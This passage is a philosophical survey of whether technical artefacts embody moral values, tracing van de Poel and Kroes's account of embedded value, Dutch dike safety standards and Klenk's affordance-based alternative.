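Van de Poel and Kroes could answer that the surgeon's reason ultimately comes from the patient's life. That seems right, but it shows only that the scalpel's value is derivative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says of extrinsic value in general that a chain of means adds nothing to the value of its end, but that it would be unwarranted to deny that the means are good in any respectable sense. Van de Poel and Kroes say only that instrumental value cannot "always" be associated with reasons.

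Their case against neutrality doesn't need the stronger conclusion. If both sides agree that artefacts are useful, the dispute must be about final value, whether or not usefulness is also a value. But the answer about the surgeon could cause a problem later. If her reason to use the scalpel comes from the patient's life, people's reason to maintain a dike may likewise come from the safety of those behind it, and that reason would not show that the dike is valuable for its own sake.

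### From N2′ to N3

Setting aside instrumental value leaves two versions of the neutrality thesis. One concerns intrinsic final value:

N2′: Technical artefacts cannot embody moral intrinsic final values.

Van de Poel and Kroes think N2′ is hard or impossible to deny. On the Delft account, an object is an artefact only because of its function, which depends on human intentions. Intrinsic value cannot depend on anything outside the object. So if a bridge had intrinsic final value, it would have it only as a lump of stone and steel, not as a bridge, and most people don't think such lumps have that value. N2′ is therefore close to true by definition, but we learn little about technology from it. Pitt looked for racism in the bricks of an overpass and found none, which at most confirms N2′.

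The other version concerns extrinsic final value:

N2″: Technical artefacts cannot embody moral extrinsic final values.

N2″ is false only if extrinsic final value exists. Van de Poel and Kroes give the examples of a rare stamp, the last surviving vase from a period, and a mother's wedding ring. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend the idea at length and add Princess Diana's dress, Napoleon's hat and a gun used at Verdun. The wedding ring is special because of its relation to the mother who wore it, which is something outside the ring itself, but her children can treasure it without treating it as a means to anything.

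Technical artefacts can be valuable in this way too. A car from the 1920s may have final value because few are left, and the guillotine that killed Louis XVI may have it because of its place in history. Van de Poel and Kroes reject these as counterexamples because their value is unrelated to their designed features. The car, for example, became rare because other people scrapped theirs. It also isn't obvious that the car's value is moral.

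Franssen (2014) helps to explain the problem with such examples, which is that they are about individual objects rather than kinds of artefact. A family may cherish the medal that deflected a bullet from a great-grandfather in the trenches, but other medals of the same design don't share its value. If a pebble had deflected the bullet, the family could cherish the pebble instead. Designers usually make a type of thing, so if they have embedded safety in a speed bump, we would expect every sound copy to have it.

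Van de Poel and Kroes therefore need to restrict which properties can generate the value. They borrow a distinction from Dancy, a British moral philosopher who holds that context can change a feature's value, or turn it from good to bad. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy argues that this is true even of intrinsic value.

Dancy separates the features that generate a value, called its resultance base, from other features that affect whether they can do so. The supervenience base is much wider. According to *Particularism and Supervenience*, Dancy takes it to consist of all of an object's non-moral features. Van de Poel and Kroes include the context in which people use the artefact.

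A smoke alarm illustrates the difference between a resultance base and the wider supervenience base. The alarm's sensor and siren make it good for safety, so they are its resultance base. Whether it protects anyone also depends on the rest of the supervenience base, such as whether the battery is charged and whether someone is near enough to hear. If the owner hangs the alarm in a deserted warehouse, it may never save anybody, even though its resultance base hasn't changed. A sleeper's good hearing may be necessary for the alarm to save a life, but it isn't what makes the alarm a safety device.

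Van de Poel and Kroes have to change Dancy's distinction before they can use it, because Dancy appears to limit the resultance base to intrinsic properties. That would exclude an artefact's function and lead back to N2′. They therefore include relational properties that help to define the artefact, but exclude those it has only because of a particular context of use.

They consider including only the properties that an object needs to count as a technical artefact at all. That might suit someone who wants to know which values technology in general embodies. But they want to know whether designers can embed a specific value in a specific artefact, so they identify the resultance base with the properties designed into it. The last version of the neutrality thesis is then:

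N3: An artefact's designed properties cannot be the resultance base of a moral value that is extrinsic and final.

This lets van de Poel and Kroes accept much of what defenders of neutrality say about use. Context affects whether a smoke alarm saves lives or a speed bump makes a road safer, so it affects realized value. But embedded value comes from the design, as a potential that may go unfulfilled. One can therefore deny N3 without claiming that all artefacts have embedded values, or that those values are always realized.

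N3 is also harder to refute than the earlier versions. Anyone who accepts N1 must also accept N2″ and N3, but someone can accept N3 and still think the guillotine has a moral final value because of its history. A counterexample to N3 would therefore refute N1 and N2″ too.

A defender of neutrality can still object to how van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the two bases. According to the neutrality thesis, moral value comes from use, but they exclude the context of use from the resultance base by definition. They treat designers and users differently because they think designers' intentions determine what kind of artefact something is. Philosophers who think users also help determine this would have to include some facts about use in the resultance base.

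### How much depends on extrinsic final value

If there are no extrinsic final values, N3 is true and the neutrality thesis survives. Van de Poel and Kroes acknowledge that the notion is controversial but rely mostly on other philosophers' examples to make it plausible.

Ross and others deny that objects such as rings and frying pans have final value. For Ross, only facts can have it. He would say that the fact that the pan plays a certain role in people's lives is good for its own sake, and that the pan is good only through its relation to that fact. The role is part of the fact, though not of the pan, so the fact's value is intrinsic. If every example can be translated in this way, no examples of extrinsic final value remain.

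Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the explanation. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. It is also unclear whether the translation should refer to the fact that the wilderness exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody wilfully destroys it.

They suggest that the translation attracts philosophers partly because it is simple, and partly because many connect value with preferring and promoting, which are responses to states of affairs. But people also cherish, protect and respect things themselves. The point seems convincing for wilderness, which people can think worth protecting even if nobody could ever visit it.

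Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are less sure how to answer Michael Zimmerman, who asks why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters does not. They call this "a fair worry" and leave it to a fuller theory of what is valuable. It is harder for Van de Poel and Kroes to leave the question open, since the dikes and speed bumps they go on to discuss are valuable because of what they do.

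Most people would gladly swap a dike for a better one, but few would swap their mother's wedding ring even for an exact copy. If engineers built a new barrier further out that made the old dike redundant, people might lose their reason to maintain it. People usually treat a means this way. Korsgaard's frying pan is a better comparison than the ring, since its final value depends on its being useful. But the pan's beautiful enamel gives people something to value besides good frying, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a dike.

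Part of the difficulty is that "final value" can mean two things. Franssen (2014) notes that people use the word "values" for ideals such as justice and privacy, and also speak of the value of objects. Safety is a final value in the sense that people want it for its own sake, but an object that provides safety isn't necessarily valuable for its own sake.

The notion of embedded value does not require that further step. Ross could accept that engineers design a dike for safety, that it can provide safety when people use it properly, and that it may still fail in practice. He would only add that the final value belongs to the fact that people are safe. This view is enough to distinguish designed, embedded and realized value, and to check whether a design serves the value its makers intended. But N3 is refuted only if the dike itself has a final value because of its design.

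## 2014: the two conditions for an embedded value

Van de Poel and Kroes argue against N3 mainly with the example of a sea dike. A dike's function is to stop the sea from flooding the land behind it, which is a means to a final value, the safety of the people who live there. But they argue that the function is hard to separate from the final value, because one could equally say that a dike's function is to provide safety from flooding. Engineers and lawmakers seem to think of dikes this way, since they base design requirements and legal norms on safety. A dike's function results from its designed properties, so if the function and the final value coincide, those properties generate the final value too, and N3 is false.

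This is a quick inference from what a dike is for to what kind of value it has. Still, people's willingness to replace an old dike with a better one suggests that they value it as a means.

Van de Poel and Kroes also argue from people's attitudes. We may admire or cherish pacemakers because engineers designed them to save lives. If the engineers had designed them so badly that they were likely to kill their users, we might still admire the engineers' intentions but would have no reason to admire the devices. So our admiration depends on what the device can do as well as why people made it. Ross could still reply that we really cherish the fact that patients survive. But the examples also support a general account of how designers embed a value, and that account doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

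### The conditions and the "because"

According to van de Poel and Kroes, a technical artefact x has an embedded value V if three things are true (V here stands for any value):

1. Designers designed x for V.
2. x is conducive to V, which means that its designed properties have the potential to achieve V or contribute to it in appropriate circumstances.
3. x is conducive to V because designers designed it for V.

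They count the first two as the conditions and the third as a link between them. The conditions resemble the Delft account of functions, under which an artefact has a function only if its designers intended that function and the artefact can perform it.

Designers can meet the design condition just by trying to embed a value, but the conduciveness condition also requires the attempt to succeed. In 2014, van de Poel and Kroes claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, and left open whether they are necessary. That lets them conclude that an artefact has an embedded value but never that it lacks one. Van de Poel's 2020 version requires both conditions, so it allows the conclusion that an artefact lacks an embedded value, but it also makes the designers' intentions necessary.

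The "because" matters when an artefact meets both conditions by coincidence. Suppose a company wants a safer kettle and adds a light to warn that the water is hot, but the light is too dim to see. To save metal, the company also makes the kettle smaller, so it holds less boiling water and causes milder scalds when someone knocks it over. The company designed the kettle for safety, and the kettle is conducive to safety, but it would be just as safe if nobody had cared about safety. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, safety is therefore not an embedded value of the kettle. In practice, the company could go back to a larger kettle when metal gets cheaper and make it less safe without noticing.

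Van de Poel and Kroes explain the link by saying that the design aim must help explain why the artefact serves the value. This is rather loose. Suppose a council paints a road to make its bends easier to see. The paint does nothing for visibility, but it happens to give tyres a better grip. The council would not have painted the road without wanting to make it safer, so the aim helps explain the added safety, but the improvement is still a fluke. To exclude such cases, one could require the artefact to serve the value in roughly the way its designers planned. It is hard to say how rough the match may be, because engineers sometimes build things that work well for reasons they only partly understand.

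### From a value to a design requirement

Designers can design an artefact for a value, such as safety, to different degrees. At a minimum, van de Poel and Kroes say, they must have tried to give the artefact the capacity to serve the value. They may also have optimized it for the value, tried to prevent uses that would damage the value, or adapted the artefact to the circumstances in which people usually have reason to respond positively to the value. Designing for a value doesn't require the method of value sensitive design, and van de Poel and Kroes think the practice is probably as old as designing.

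*Translating Values into Design Requirements* (van de Poel, 2013) describes how designers use a "values hierarchy" to turn a general value, such as the safety of a wall, into a specific requirement, such as its thickness. Values are at the top of the hierarchy, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. The norms include goals that the design should reach, and the design requirements are specific enough for an engineer to check.

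His main example is housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, which engineers had little idea how to design for. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, supplied the norms, and the European Union turned them into requirements. These are some of its 1999 requirements for aviaries, in which hens can move between several levels:

| Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|
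| Hens should have enough living space | At most nine hens per square metre of usable area |
| Hens should be able to lay eggs in nests | At least one nest for every seven hens |
| Hens should be able to scratch and take dust baths | At least 250 cm² of littered area per hen |
| Hens should be able to rest on perches | At least 15 cm of perch per hen, without sharp edges |

Going down the hierarchy is called specification. Going up means asking what each requirement is for. Hens get nests for the sake of their welfare, and this relation doesn't hold in reverse. Because a higher level gives the reason for a lower one, an investigator can use the hierarchy to reconstruct which values a design was meant to serve, even if the designers never wrote them down.

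However, nobody can deduce the requirements from the value. Specification adds information about the particular case and usually involves judgement, so several specifications may be defensible. Van de Poel proposes some tests for a good specification: the norms should be an appropriate response to the value and, together, a sufficient one, and any design that meets the requirements should also satisfy the norms.

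The European rules of the 1980s fail the test of sufficiency. They required at least 450 cm² of floor per hen (less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper), a minimum cage height, a feeding trough and a limit on the slope of the floor. They did not require nests, litter or perches. Conventional battery cages could not provide these, and lawmakers thought banning the cages was economically undesirable. An engineer could therefore meet every requirement and still build a cage that did very little for the hens. The gap between designed and embedded value here comes from the specification, not from bad engineering.

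Designers of a chemical plant, for example, might turn the norm of maximizing operational safety into a more specific requirement. They could aim to minimize the probability of fatal accidents by adding redundant safety valves, assuming that staff operate the plant appropriately. This requirement narrows the goal (fatal accidents), the scope (appropriate operation) and the means (valves). It leaves out accidents that only injure people. Van de Poel says this may be acceptable if statistics show that fatal and non-fatal accidents in such plants rise and fall together. Otherwise, the designers need another requirement. If the main danger is a toxic leak rather than an explosion, replacing the toxic substance may work better than adding valves.

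Before specifying a value, designers also have to decide what it means. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on a lecture by van de Poel, criticizes his three-level diagram for leaving out this step. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives it more attention, using the example of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to decide who sees their data and to change their minds later. If it means that information should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, designers have to build those rules into the app. An app could therefore have privacy as an embedded value in one sense but not in another, so two people may disagree about whether it embodies privacy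 even if they agree about everything it does.

### Applying the conditions

The sea dike clearly meets both conditions. Its designers intend it to protect against flooding, and a sound dike can do so because they chose its height and materials for that purpose.

An ordinary knife is useful for cutting bread, and eating bread may contribute to health or survival. But a knife's function is only to cut, and its designers did not design it to make people healthy, so Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that it doesn't embody those final values. Van de Poel later applied the same reasoning to a bread knife that someone uses to kill. The knife is conducive to killing, but nobody designed it for that, so it doesn't embody the corresponding disvalue (a negative value). A knife can still have embedded values. If the maker shaped the handle to stop fingers from slipping onto the blade, the user's safety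 may well be one.

A hygrometer measures humidity. Museums use hygrometers to protect valuable paintings, but van de Poel and Kroes think it makes no sense to call protecting paintings the instrument's function. Using a hygrometer for something else isn't improper, whereas using a speed bump for reckless driving normally is. They allow that a special "museum hygrometer", if one existed, might have the function of protecting paintings. Two physically identical instruments could therefore have different embedded values, if one company designed its hygrometer for museums and another designed the same device for general use. This fits an account that includes the designers' aims, though it may seem odd to people who think of embedded value as something inside the object.

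By contrast, the badly designed pacemaker doesn't help people live, even when doctors and patients use it correctly. Its designers wanted it to, so the value is designed but not embedded.

A safe chemical plant shows that an embedded value need not be part of an artefact's function. The plant's function is to produce chemicals, which does not contribute to safety. But van de Poel and Kroes say that when people call such a plant safe, they mean that it was designed for safety and that accidents are unlikely if the staff operate it properly, not just that the staff are careful. The plant therefore meets both conditions.

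The Long Island overpasses are a harder case, even if one accepts Winner's disputed story for the sake of argument, as van de Poel and Kroes do. The function of an overpass is to carry one road over another, so keeping out buses and their passengers is a side effect. A side effect is usually not enough to embed a value or disvalue, because it may come from an unusual use or setting. But in Winner's story, Moses intended this side effect and made the bridges low enough to produce it. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that the bridges embody the disvalue of racism. If the bridges had been too high to stop a bus, people would have reason to condemn Moses but not the bridges.

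Van de Poel and Kroes also say that this history of intentions gives the bridges a symbolic meaning. That part of the argument is weaker, because they refused to count the guillotine's historical value against the neutrality thesis. The better reason for treating the bridges differently is that they exclude people through their designed height, whereas the guillotine's blade would have been the same whether or not it killed a king.

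| Artefact | Value or disvalue | Designed? | Embedded? | Realized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Safety from flooding | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it keeps the water out |
| Ordinary knife | Health | No | No | Sometimes, through what people cut and eat |
| Hygrometer | Protection of paintings | No | No | Yes, in a museum that acts on the readings |
| Badly designed pacemaker | Human life and well-being | Yes | No | No |
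| Safe chemical plant | Safety | Yes | Yes | Usually, but perhaps not if staff ignore procedures |
| Overpasses in Winner's story | Racism (disvalue) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they keep people from the beaches |

### Why good intentions and good results are not enough

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to certify a self-driving car as safe. The maker can prove that it wanted a safe car, but so could the makers of the bad pacemaker. The regulator could instead wait to see how the car performs on the road. Van de Poel objected in 2020 that this evidence arrives only once the car is in operation, when people are already exposed to the danger. It may also be misleading. If one of the cars causes an accident that kills several people, safety was not realized on that occasion, but the car isn't necessarily unsafe. The circumstances may have been exceptional, or someone may have used the car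 in an irregular way. In his terms, intentions and outcomes can both be the wrong kind of reason for judging the car, because they may depend on the maker, the user or bad luck.

Good outcomes can mislead too. The following calculation is an illustration with two imaginary dikes. The strong dike can hold back any water level up to one that the sea has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding each year. The weak dike can hold back only a level that the sea has a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding each year. Assume that these chances stay the same, that the years are independent, and that the land stays dry unless the water exceeds the design level. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years without exceedance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 50 years:

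- The strong dike has a 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5% chance of no exceedance, and so about a 0.5% chance of at least one.
- The weak dike has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5% chance of no exceedance, and so about a 39.5% chance of at least one.

The weak dike will therefore probably have a perfect record after 50 years, so realized safety is weak evidence of embedded safety when the danger is rare. An inspector who initially thought a dike was equally likely to be the strong or the weak one should be only about 62% confident that it is the strong one after a perfect 50-year record (0.995 / (0.995 + 0.605)). The weak dike's chance of a perfect record would take about 300 years to fall to 5%.

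Failure would be more informative, because an exceedance within 50 years is about 80 times as likely with the weak dike as with the strong one. This doesn't contradict van de Poel's point about the car, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often a sound system would fail. Even a very safe model of car will have some accidents if people drive it far enough, so one accident is weak evidence that the model is unsafe. A strong dike should almost never fail, so one failure is much stronger evidence that a dike is weak.

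The Netherlands has had to act on this kind of uncertainty. When the rivers rose dangerously in the 1990s, the authorities evacuated 250,000 people because nobody could guarantee that the levees would hold, according to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017). No major flood followed, but that did not prove the levees were strong enough, and the government started a programme to reinforce them.

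The two imaginary dikes also show that the account lacks a threshold for how much safety is enough. A dike either meets the conditions or doesn't, but safety comes in degrees. Even the weak dike adds some safety, and its designers presumably meant it to, so it seems to meet the conditions. Denying that it has embedded safety would require such a threshold.

Dutch law sets the level of protection that dikes must provide. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in 1953, the government set up the Delta Commission to prevent another such disaster. The Commission proposed water levels that dikes must withstand. For the west of the country, it chose a level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any given year. Standards elsewhere were less strict, down to 1 in 250. These numbers are the probability that water exceeds the chosen level, which is different from the probability of a flood.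 According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Commission's cost-benefit analysis implied that the yearly probability of flooding in Central Holland should be below 8 in a million. The Commission advised the 1-in-10,000 level partly because it assumed that dikes would have extra strength.

Like the early rules for battery cages, the old standard specified only part of what mattered. It gave a water level but no figure for the dike's strength, which depends on width and materials as well as height, so a dike may be high enough and still give way. Since January 2017, Dutch law has therefore set a maximum probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, which accounts for both the water and the dike's strength.

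The current standards start from the value more directly. Nobody behind the dikes should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection calculates this risk as follows:

individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction)

Mortality is the chance that someone present during the flood dies, and the evacuation fraction is the share of people who leave beforehand. In a large, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes), mortality is about 1%. The permitted probability of flooding there is 1 in 1,000 a year if nobody can leave in time, and 1 in 100 if 90% can. The safety of the people behind a dike thus depends on roads and warnings as well as on the dike, so these are among the "appropriate circumstances".

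This minimum sets the standard for only about a third of the stretches of dike. A stricter standard applies where a cost-benefit analysis justifies it, and the government also tightened the standards for six stretches where a flood could kill very many people. The analysis counts each death as a loss of €6.7 million, so the final requirement reflects economic efficiency as well as safety.

Each stretch has a maximum permitted probability and a stricter alert value, which gives the authorities time to reinforce the dike before it reaches the maximum. A decree in the Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch official gazette, sets the maximum at 1 in 1,000 and the alert value at 1 in 3,000 for one stretch from January 2026. The Environment Act kept both values under new names when it replaced the Water Act in 2024 (Staatscourant, 2023).

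According to the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection, most of the main flood defences do not yet meet the current standards. The programme aims to make them comply by 2050. Even so, the Netherlands has not had another flood disaster like the one in 1953. The substandard dikes have some embedded safety, but less than the law now requires, and decades without a disaster could not have shown this shortfall.

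### Proper use as a test

Neither the maker's intentions nor the record of outcomes is enough to show which values an artefact embodies. Embedded value is a potential, so nobody can observe it directly. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest inferring it from the values an artefact realizes in several different settings. They also suggest a more direct method, which is to identify embedded value with the value the artefact realizes when people use it properly. Designers can then check whether following the use plan produces the value they intended.

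Van de Poel recommends that the team use a prototype according to the plan to see whether it realizes the intended value. The team can then try unexpected uses to find out how robust the design is. For the self-driving car, the first test would mean driving it in the conditions its makers specify, with users who follow the instructions, before it goes on sale. An accident during this test would be more relevant than one after the owner had covered a sensor with tape.

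Dikes are harder to test in this way because engineers can't produce a 1-in-10,000-year storm, so they have to calculate how a dike would behave. They extrapolate from perhaps a hundred years of water measurements to levels that nobody has ever seen, and the Expertise Network for Flood Protection stresses that the results are uncertain. A judgement about embedded safety can therefore be wrong too, but it has the advantage of being about the dike itself rather than about luck with storms over the last 50 years.

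The test also covers only part of the account. The small kettle would pass, because it causes milder scalds when people use it as intended. To find out whether it is safer because its designers aimed at safety, one must check design documents or ask the designers.

Van de Poel and Kroes acknowledge two limits of their account. One is that proper use may not determine which value results, because different settings can lead to different values even if everyone follows the plan. Energy-saving light bulbs are an example, although van de Poel and Kroes use them only to illustrate an embedded value. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports that more efficient bulbs did not bring the expected environmental benefits, because people started using more lamps in more places. A family that only replaces its old bulbs saves energy, but one that also lights its garden all night may use more than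 before, even though both use the bulbs as the manufacturer intended. One could say that the bulb embodies sustainability because it uses little energy for the light it gives, but then the verdict depends on a comparison with other bulbs and not only on what proper use brings about.

The other limit is that designers can choose an unrealistic idea of proper use. Suppose the maker of a self-driving car instructs the owner to watch the road for hours without distraction and to take over within half a second. The car might be very safe with an owner who could do this. The maker could then claim that safety is an embedded value and blame every accident on improper use. Van de Poel and Kroes recognize this danger and say that such a success would hardly matter for value sensitive design, which ultimately aims to realize values in practice.

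Their remedy is to make designers responsible for anticipating how people will actually use an artefact. Designers may sometimes ask people to change their habits, but at other times they should adapt their idea of proper use to what they can realistically expect. They should also monitor what happens and use the results to improve the design. This advice is sensible, but it gives designers a duty without changing the definition, so the car with the impossible instructions could still meet the conditions. A stricter definition could count a use as proper only if ordinary competent users can be expected to manage it. The regulator would then need evidence about drivers as well as the car, such as how long people can stay attentive when they have nothing to do.

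## 2020: whether designers' intentions are needed

In 2014, van de Poel and Kroes proposed that a value is embedded in a technology if the technology was designed for that value and is conducive to it. In a footnote in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, they wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether these conditions are also necessary, that is, whether a value can be embedded only if both are met.

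By 2020, van de Poel was treating designers' intentions as necessary. He repeated the 2014 formula that an artefact embodies a value *if* its designed properties can contribute to that value because of the design, and inferred that both conditions have to hold. This doesn't follow, just as "if it's a poodle, it's a dog" doesn't imply that all dogs are poodles. The philosopher Michael Klenk, who published a detailed criticism of the account that year, also read the formula as stating a necessary condition.

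In 2014, Van de Poel and Kroes already seemed to treat designers' intentions as necessary for embedded value. They denied that an ordinary knife or hygrometer embodies a final value, which wouldn't follow if intention were merely sufficient. But their main argument didn't require intention to be necessary. To refute the neutrality thesis, they needed only some artefacts with embedded values, so they could set aside features that nobody intended. They gave the example of cars, which pollute because of how engineers design them, although the engineers don't aim at pollution. Cars might embody a disvalue by polluting if intention is only sufficient, but not if it is necessary.

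### Whether an embedded value can change

Klenk first objects that the account fixes an artefact's value at its origin, because the value depends on what the designers intended and nobody can go back and change that. He calls this the "original sin" objection. On this account, a sound dike would still embody safety in a world without people. Defenders of the account could compare the dike to the Mona Lisa, which seems beautiful even if nobody is left to look at it. Klenk replies that technology differs from art in this respect. He thinks supporters of neutrality go too far when they say that value depends only on use, but that it is also too strong to say that actual use makes no difference.

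On the intentional account, an artefact can lose its value, for instance if a dike crumbles until it no longer holds back the sea. Klenk argues that it cannot exchange one value for another, although people often put old objects to new purposes. He cites research that distinguishes three forms of appropriation:

- **Reinterpretation:** people give an object a new meaning with little or no physical change, as with graffiti.
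- **Adaptation:** people change both its meaning and its use, as when believers play sermons on portable cassette players.
- **Reinvention:** people also change its physical structure, as with low-rider cars, which their owners rebuild to sit close to the road.

This objection works only if designers' intentions are necessary for an artefact to have a value. If designing for a value is only one way for an artefact to get it, the cassette player could acquire a religious value in another way, but the 2014 chapter doesn't describe one.

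Van de Poel answers that users can be designers too. He borrows Vermaas and Houkes's distinction between three ways of using an artefact. A passive user follows the existing use plan, for example by cutting bread with a bread knife. An idiosyncratic user departs from the plan for private purposes, like a father who soothes his baby with the hum of a blow-dryer. An innovative user develops a new plan and communicates it to others, as the father would if he recommended the trick to other parents.

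Van de Poel counts innovative use as redesign even if the object stays physically the same, because he regards an artefact as a physical structure combined with a use plan. Objects with the same structure but different plans can therefore embody different values. A preacher who teaches a congregation to listen to sermons on cassette players has redesigned the players. Organisers who put a speed bump on a racing track have redesigned the bump, which may now embody excitement.

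This covers many cases of appropriation, but it doesn't quite give Klenk what he asked for. If the use plan is part of the artefact, the organisers haven't changed the value of the road engineers' speed bump. They have made a second artefact out of the same kind of ridge. Harmful plans can also spread. If an extremist group publishes advice on attacking people with kitchen knives, a kitchen knife combined with that plan embodies killing. The same knife combined with the cook's plan does not, and nobody could distinguish the two artefacts by inspecting the knife.

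Heyndels replies to Klenk more directly by distinguishing the function that the original designer intended from the functions that later users intend. Alfred Nobel, on most accounts, did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others used it for that, which helps explain why people kept making it. Heyndels thinks that if an artefact's original function was good and most of its later uses are bad, the same artefact can come to embody a different value. This change depends on what most users do, however, and most dynamite has probably been used in mines and quarries, so his own example of a new function may not meet his condition for a new value.

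### Whose intentions count, and who can know them

Most artefacts have several designers, whose aims may conflict, and Klenk asks whose intentions determine the value. Even if the conditions are only sufficient, applying them still requires deciding whether "the designers" aimed at safety. The link between the two conditions helps, because an intention counts only if it helps explain why the artefact serves the value. A contractor's wish for profit does not explain why a speed bump slows cars, so it does not count. More than one designer's intention can still count. If one engineer adds location tracking to a phone so that parents can find lost children, and another supports it so that employers can watch their staff, the phone may embody both a value and a disvalue, which is untidy but not contradictory.

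Klenk also doubts that people can usually find out what designers intended. Nobody can perceive an intention directly, and an object's features are compatible with many intentions. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local, pleasant to touch or fashionable, or because other materials are a health hazard. Klenk allows that people can occasionally infer an intention from the object, but he thinks the account works only if they can usually do so.

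Design documents are better evidence, because designers write briefs and lists of requirements partly to make their intentions clear. Klenk accepts that these documents can be fairly reliable when they survive, and concedes that his objection would lose some of its force if missing documents were the only obstacle. He therefore adds a case in which the documents are complete. A designer makes a prototype and records what it is for. Someone else then makes physically indistinguishable copies with very different intentions, and records those intentions too. On the intentional account, the prototype and the copies may embody different values. Klenk says this leaves it uncertain whose intentions count.

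But nobody in this story lacks information about intentions. The remaining question is whether identical objects can differ in value, and van de Poel and Kroes accept that they can, as with the museum hygrometer. Klenk can't reject this in general either, since he accepts that a wedding ring can be valuable because of its history, which an exact copy wouldn't have.

The result is harder to accept for a value like safety. Suppose a film company copies a working smoke alarm to use as a prop, and a stagehand takes the copy home, where it would wake the family in a fire as reliably as the original. It would be odd to say that only the original embodies safety. If the conditions are merely sufficient, we don't have to deny that the copy does too, because it may embody safety for some other reason.

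Historians can sometimes recover a maker's purpose long afterwards, although the argument over Moses's bridges shows how hard this can be. That difficulty is a drawback for an account that is supposed to help engineers and regulators. It matters less to engineers, who know what they are trying to do, than to an outsider who has only the product.

Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also objects that if designers' intentions determine an artefact's value, the value seems to be in the designers' heads, and there is little point in saying that the technology embodies it. Tollon overlooks the requirement that the artefact be conducive to the value. Van de Poel denies that the badly designed pacemaker embodies human well-being, even though its makers had the right intentions.

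### Klenk's affordance account

Klenk proposes to explain embedded value without designers' intentions, using the idea of an affordance. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. For example, a flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, so a surface that affords sitting to an adult may not afford it to a child. Don Norman, who introduced the idea to designers, pointed out that a heavy chair affords lifting to strong people but not to weak ones. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes an affordance as arising from the relationship between an object and its user.

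On Klenk's definition, an artefact x embodies a value V if and only if:

1. x affords an ability A to a set of subjects S in conditions C, and
2. there is reason to respond positively to A, in which case the value is positive, or negatively, in which case it is negative.

Klenk's main example is the AK-47 assault rifle. It lets people kill easily, meaning that someone who chooses to kill with it has a significant chance of succeeding. People have moral reason to oppose the enabling of killing, so the rifle is morally bad, whatever its designers had in mind. This holds even if nobody fires it. Klenk imagines a 3D printer making an AK-47 on a remote, uninhabited planet. The rifle still affords shooting, because anyone who was there and wanted to shoot could.

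Klenk sees advantages in this account. It allows embedded values to change when people's abilities or circumstances change. Physically identical objects no longer differ in value merely because their makers had different intentions. Engineers can also investigate embedded values with ordinary research methods, by measuring which actions a product makes likely in a given setting and then asking whether those actions are desirable.

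The definition has a gap, though, because its second clause doesn't mention V. We can use it to show that a dike embodies something positive, but not that the value is safety. Klenk could repair this by requiring that the reason for welcoming the ability come from V. The word "ability" is a bigger problem. It suits chairs and rifles, which people use, but a dike protects even a sleeping villager who has never heard of it. One could say that the dike gives the villager the ability to live there safely, but it is harder to name an ability that car exhaust gives to a pedestrian who breathes it in.

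Klenk supports the account with an argument in five steps:

1. An artefact embodies affordances.
2. An affordance is a response-dependent property.
3. An artefact therefore embodies response-dependent properties.
4. A response-dependent property is a value.
5. An artefact therefore embodies values.

Klenk calls a property response-dependent if it depends on both the object's own attributes and its context. Such a property can still be objective. If being red means looking red to normal observers in normal circumstances, a tomato can be red while nobody is looking at it. Similarly, a chair in an empty room still affords sitting. The first two steps seem reasonable under this definition, and the third follows from them.

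The fourth step is false if taken literally. Being the heaviest object in the room depends on an object's weight and its context, so it is a response-dependent property by Klenk's definition, but it isn't a value. Klenk's defence of the step supports only a weaker claim, that an artefact's affordances can be *valuable*. He compares them to human dispositions such as truthfulness, which is useful but also seems good for its own sake, even in a person who never has occasion to show it. He suggests that an armchair's affordance of comfort may likewise be good for its own sake as well as a means to happiness.

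If the fourth step is only that some affordances are valuable, the conclusion no longer follows. A thing can have a valuable property without being good itself, as a swindler may have an excellent memory. Klenk needs a further premise, that an artefact with a valuable affordance thereby embodies a value. But this premise is the affordance account itself, so the argument can't independently support that account. Van de Poel raised a related objection, that the value might belong to the affordance, or to the action it makes possible, and not to the artefact. Klenk answers that affording something is a property of the artefact. He adds that the intentional account is no better off, because intentions lie outside the artefact too. That is a fair point against van de Poel, but it doesn't supply the missing premise.

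The comparison with truthfulness is also doubtful. We may respect a truthful person whose honesty is never tested, but it is hard to see what would be good about a comfortable chair that nobody will ever sit in. Klenk therefore has the same difficulty with final value as van de Poel and Kroes have with the dike. Here too, it is enough for most purposes that the design makes something good or bad possible.

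### The bread knife and the spoon

Van de Poel keeps the intention condition mainly because he thinks artefacts would otherwise embody far too many values. People can kill with a bread knife, so without the condition, he argues, we would have to say that it embodies the disvalue of killing. The same problem would arise for nearly every artefact, since nearly all of them can be misused.

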